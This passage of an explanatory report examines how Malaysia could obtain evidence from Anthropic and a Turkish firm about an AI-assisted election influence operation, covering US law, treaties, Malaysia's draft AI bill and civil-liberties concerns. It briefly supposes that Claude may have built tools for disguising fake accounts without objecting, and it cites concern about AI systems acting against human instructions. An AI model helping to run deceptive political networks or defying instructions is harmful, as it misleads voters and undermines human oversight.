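A voluntary answer would be the quickest way to get information from Anthropic, and American law allows one within limits. The main restriction is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that carry, store or process electronic communications for the public. It distinguishes the contents of communications from customer records, such as names, payment methods and login times.

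Under the act, a company may give customer records to anyone other than an American government body without a court order. The act defines "governmental entity" as a federal or state one, so a foreign regulator does not count. Under American law, Anthropic could therefore probably tell the MCMC who opened the account and how they paid for it. Its contract with the customer or other laws might still restrict this, including European data protection law if the customer was in Europe.

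The rules on contents are stricter. A company covered by the act can't normally hand a customer's messages to a foreign government, even if it wants to. Exceptions include cases where the customer consents or where disclosure is necessary to protect the company's own rights or property. Another exception covers countries whose agreements with the United States let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Malaysia doesn't.

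It isn't settled whether conversations with an AI model count as protected communications. Congress wrote the act for email and rented computer storage, and a person typing to Claude isn't writing to another human. Anthropic has publicly quoted the operators' sales documentation, so it evidently believes it may disclose some of the material. A cautious lawyer might still advise it not to hand over the full conversations without an American court order.

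Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with authorities where the law requires it, or where the company believes disclosure would help prevent illegal activity or protect people's rights. But the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to answering a foreign regulator. Malaysia can reasonably ask for the customer's identity and an explanation of the findings, but it will probably have to go through a court to get the conversations.

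Anthropic probably won't delete the evidence soon. Under retention rules it published in 2025, it may keep conversations that break its usage policy for up to two years. For an account that Anthropic closed in the summer of 2026, that period would run into 2028, though the rules would let Anthropic delete the conversations sooner.

### Going through the American courts

If Anthropic refuses, or if the law prevents it from answering, Malaysia can use a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States that came into force in 2009. Under such treaties, one country's authorities collect evidence for a criminal case in the other. The process has roughly five steps:

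1. The MCMC or the police open a criminal investigation and identify a suspected offence.
2. Malaysia's Attorney General sends the US Department of Justice the facts, the relevant law and a list of the records it wants.
3. The department checks the request against the treaty and American law, and may ask for more detail.
4. An American prosecutor asks a federal court for an order. To get the contents of conversations, the prosecutor needs a warrant and must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime.
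5. Anthropic gives the records to American officials, who send them to Malaysia.

Malaysia may not have taken the first step, because the commission is not known to have opened a case file. A regulator can ask a company out of general interest to explain its report, but it can't use this treaty without a criminal matter.

It is also slow. A panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. If that still holds, a request sent in early December 2026 would get an answer in October 2027, after the most likely date for the general election.

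American law protects a great deal of false and hostile political speech, so a request based on section 233 or on racial hostility could run into trouble at the third or fourth step. Data theft and fraud would be a better basis because they are also crimes in the United States, but Malaysian investigators would then need some evidence that the operators had stolen the voter records.

Without going through the government, someone involved in a foreign lawsuit, or seriously preparing one, can also use a federal law to ask an American court to order evidence from a company in its district. The opposition politician in the dossiers could prepare a defamation case in Malaysia and ask a court in California for the account holder's name. The judge could refuse, and the restriction on contents might still apply.

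### Evidence in Turkey

The Istanbul company's contracts, invoices and staff are in Turkey, so Turkish authorities could answer questions about the seller that Anthropic can't. Malaysia and Turkey are not known to have a treaty like Malaysia's with the United States. Malaysia's Attorney General could still send a request to the Turkish justice ministry, which can help under Turkish law if it expects Malaysia to do the same for Turkey. The ministry would pass the request to a local prosecutor, who could question managers or ask a court to order a search.

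Both countries have also joined the United Nations convention against organised crime, which obliges members to help one another with serious cross-border cases. It applies mainly to groups of three or more people who commit offences for gain, and it defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Section 233 carries two years and the data offence three, so neither would qualify, but the election offence carries five. The election charge is therefore the most likely to let Malaysia use the convention in Turkey, but it is among the least likely to succeed in the United States.

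Turkish prosecutors could also open their own case. That might be more useful than an extradition request, since Turkey's constitution bars the country from extraditing its citizens to Malaysia.

Before taking any of these formal steps, Malaysian police could ask Turkish police whether the two BBS names belong to the same company. That would require no search and no access to private messages. No Malaysian official is reported to have contacted Turkey about the case.

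### The AI bill

In its November reply, the Communications Ministry pointed to a bill meant to strengthen the rules on AI, with accountability and risk management among its aims, according to EconoTimes. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo, who heads a separate ministry, is responsible for the bill, and the National AI Office is drafting it.

The bill has already been delayed. In November 2025, The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025) described the drafting as almost finished. The office opened a public consultation on 10 July 2026, and by 5 October the government expected to introduce the bill early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). If the Prime Minister calls the general election before Parliament passes the bill, it will lapse and the next government will have to introduce it again.

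The consultation paper proposes a central AI authority with power to investigate incidents, which developers and deployers of AI would have to report. A developer is anyone who shapes what a system can do, including a company that trains a model or one that builds it into a larger product. A deployer decides how people use the system. Anthropic would count as a developer of Claude, and the platform's operators could be both developers and deployers of their own system.

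Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, says that the definition of an incident includes misuse and near misses. The platform could count as misuse, but an incident must also cause or threaten harm. The paper lists four basic kinds of harm: death, injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and a breach of any written law. Voter manipulation would most naturally count as a breach of written law, so the bill would have the same gaps as existing law. If running fake accounts isn't an offence, a company might not have to report that a customer had used its model to run them. The list isn't closed, however, and the final bill could add election interference.

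Foreign companies would probably have to comply, because the bill would cover AI systems sold or used in Malaysia. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads this scope as intentionally broad. However, that breadth wouldn't give Malaysia any more power to collect a fine in California. The government would gain more from requiring large AI companies to appoint a representative in Malaysia who could receive orders, but the law firms' summaries mention no such requirement.

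Under the proposal, a company's report would describe the incident, the likely harm, its cause and the steps taken to contain and repair it. Anthropic has already published much of that about the Malaysian case. The summaries don't mention the customer's name or payment details, which the MCMC lacks. The new authority's investigators would be expected to identify "the systems and actors involved", but it isn't clear whether they could force a company to open its records or what the penalty for refusing would be.

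The government's description suggests that incident reports would serve mainly to improve safety. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November that the reports would help the government spot patterns of risk and new weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The examples included children's emotional dependence on AI companions. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported that in October the minister linked the bill to AI systems that act against human instructions and to the misuse of identities. A rule against impersonating real people would not necessarily cover people the platform invented.

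The bill's proposed duty of care might matter more. The deputy digital minister said it would be a legal duty on those who develop and use AI systems, according to The Sun's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026). Malaysia could then ask not only what Anthropic knew about the platform's operators but also whether it had done enough to stop them. The answer might depend on whether Claude built the tools for disguising fake accounts without objecting.

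The bill wouldn't replace the laws in the table. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) described a "two-pronged approach" in June, under which prosecutors would use existing laws against people who misuse content and the new law would deal with prevention and accountability. Malaysia would still have to identify a suspect in this case and find an offence that fits.

### Duties elsewhere

The European Union has dealt with the problem of evidence held abroad more directly. Since 18 August 2026, its rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member country send an order for data straight to a service provider's representative in another. The order applies wherever the provider stores the data, and the provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Providers outside the EU that offer certain services there must appoint a representative, and fines can reach 2 per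 cent of worldwide turnover.

The system also has limits. A judge must approve orders for the most sensitive data, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A company can object if complying would break another country's law, and an American company might object on that ground to a European order for the contents of conversations. It is unclear how far the rules cover AI chatbots. Malaysia could copy the requirements for a representative and a deadline, but it is a much smaller market than the EU, which can threaten to fine companies that earn a lot of money there.

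Illinois has taken a different approach. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the governor signed a law in July that will make developers of the most advanced models undergo independent safety audits. An auditor testing a company's precautions might check whether repeated refusals lead the company to review an account, but the audit wouldn't give a foreign regulator the customer's name.

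### The case for compulsory disclosure, and the fear of it

Anthropic chose to look for this operation, publish its findings and name a company. Another AI developer could find a similar operation and say nothing, and Malaysia would never know. Anthropic could also stop publishing. Supporters of a legal duty can argue that elections shouldn't depend on a foreign company's goodwill, especially when only that company can provide the evidence. A legal deadline would also have required Anthropic to answer or explain its refusal, so Parliament wouldn't have had to argue over whether the government was waiting too patiently.

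The objection is that the power would go to an institution many Malaysians don't trust with political speech. The usual example is Section 233, under which prosecutors charged the activist Heidy Quah in 2021 over a Facebook post about the treatment of refugees in immigration detention. The court discharged Quah because the charge was defective, but Quah went on to challenge the section itself. In August 2025, the Court of Appeal held that the words "offensive" and "annoy" in the section were unconstitutional, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*. Parliament had already changed "offensive" to "grossly offensive". The Court of Appeal isn't Malaysia's highest court, and the case didn't concern the section's ban on false content, the part most relevant to an influence operation.

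Communications minister Fahmi defended keeping section 233 by saying it prevents people from misusing networks, particularly to sell pornography. The 2024 amendments increased penalties and strengthened the commission's information powers. Bernama reported that the Dewan Rakyat passed them by 59 votes to 40, with 122 members absent, which means just over a quarter of the House voted in favour.

The commission has also demanded data on a large scale before. In 2025 it told mobile phone companies to hand over call and internet records for the first three months of the year. It said the records were anonymous and would help it produce statistics on tourism and mobile coverage. Critics objected that people's movements can identify them even without a name. The episode explains why some Malaysians would hesitate to give the commission access to people's conversations with an AI model, though it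 doesn't show that the commission used the records against anyone.

Those conversations can be very revealing. An opposition party might use Claude to plan a campaign, a journalist might use it to sort leaked documents, and a citizen might ask it how to complain about the police. A duty to report "misuse" would leave a company to decide which of these broke Malaysian law. If it faced a large fine for missing something but none for reporting too much, it would probably over-report. Malaysia's vaguely worded 2018 law against fake news carried up to six years in prison and applied to foreigners abroad. Parliament passed it weeks before a general election, and police used it to investigate the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, during the campaign. Parliament repealed it the following year.

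These objections apply much more strongly to handing over conversations than to a narrower duty. A law could require an AI company to preserve the records of an account it has closed for election manipulation, to confirm receipt of a request within a fixed time, and to name the customer if a judge agrees that there is good evidence of an offence. None of this would require searching the conversations of people nobody suspects. Requiring a judge's agreement would also ease the concern about the MCMC's own role in this case.

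Even if orders need a judge's approval, a judge could properly approve one against an ordinary government critic if the law punishes false political content in general. Malaysia would have to define the deception it wants to punish, such as running networks of invented people for pay, before a disclosure duty could be reasonably safe. The consultation paper doesn't define it, and the definition may end up in the election and communications laws instead of the AI bill.
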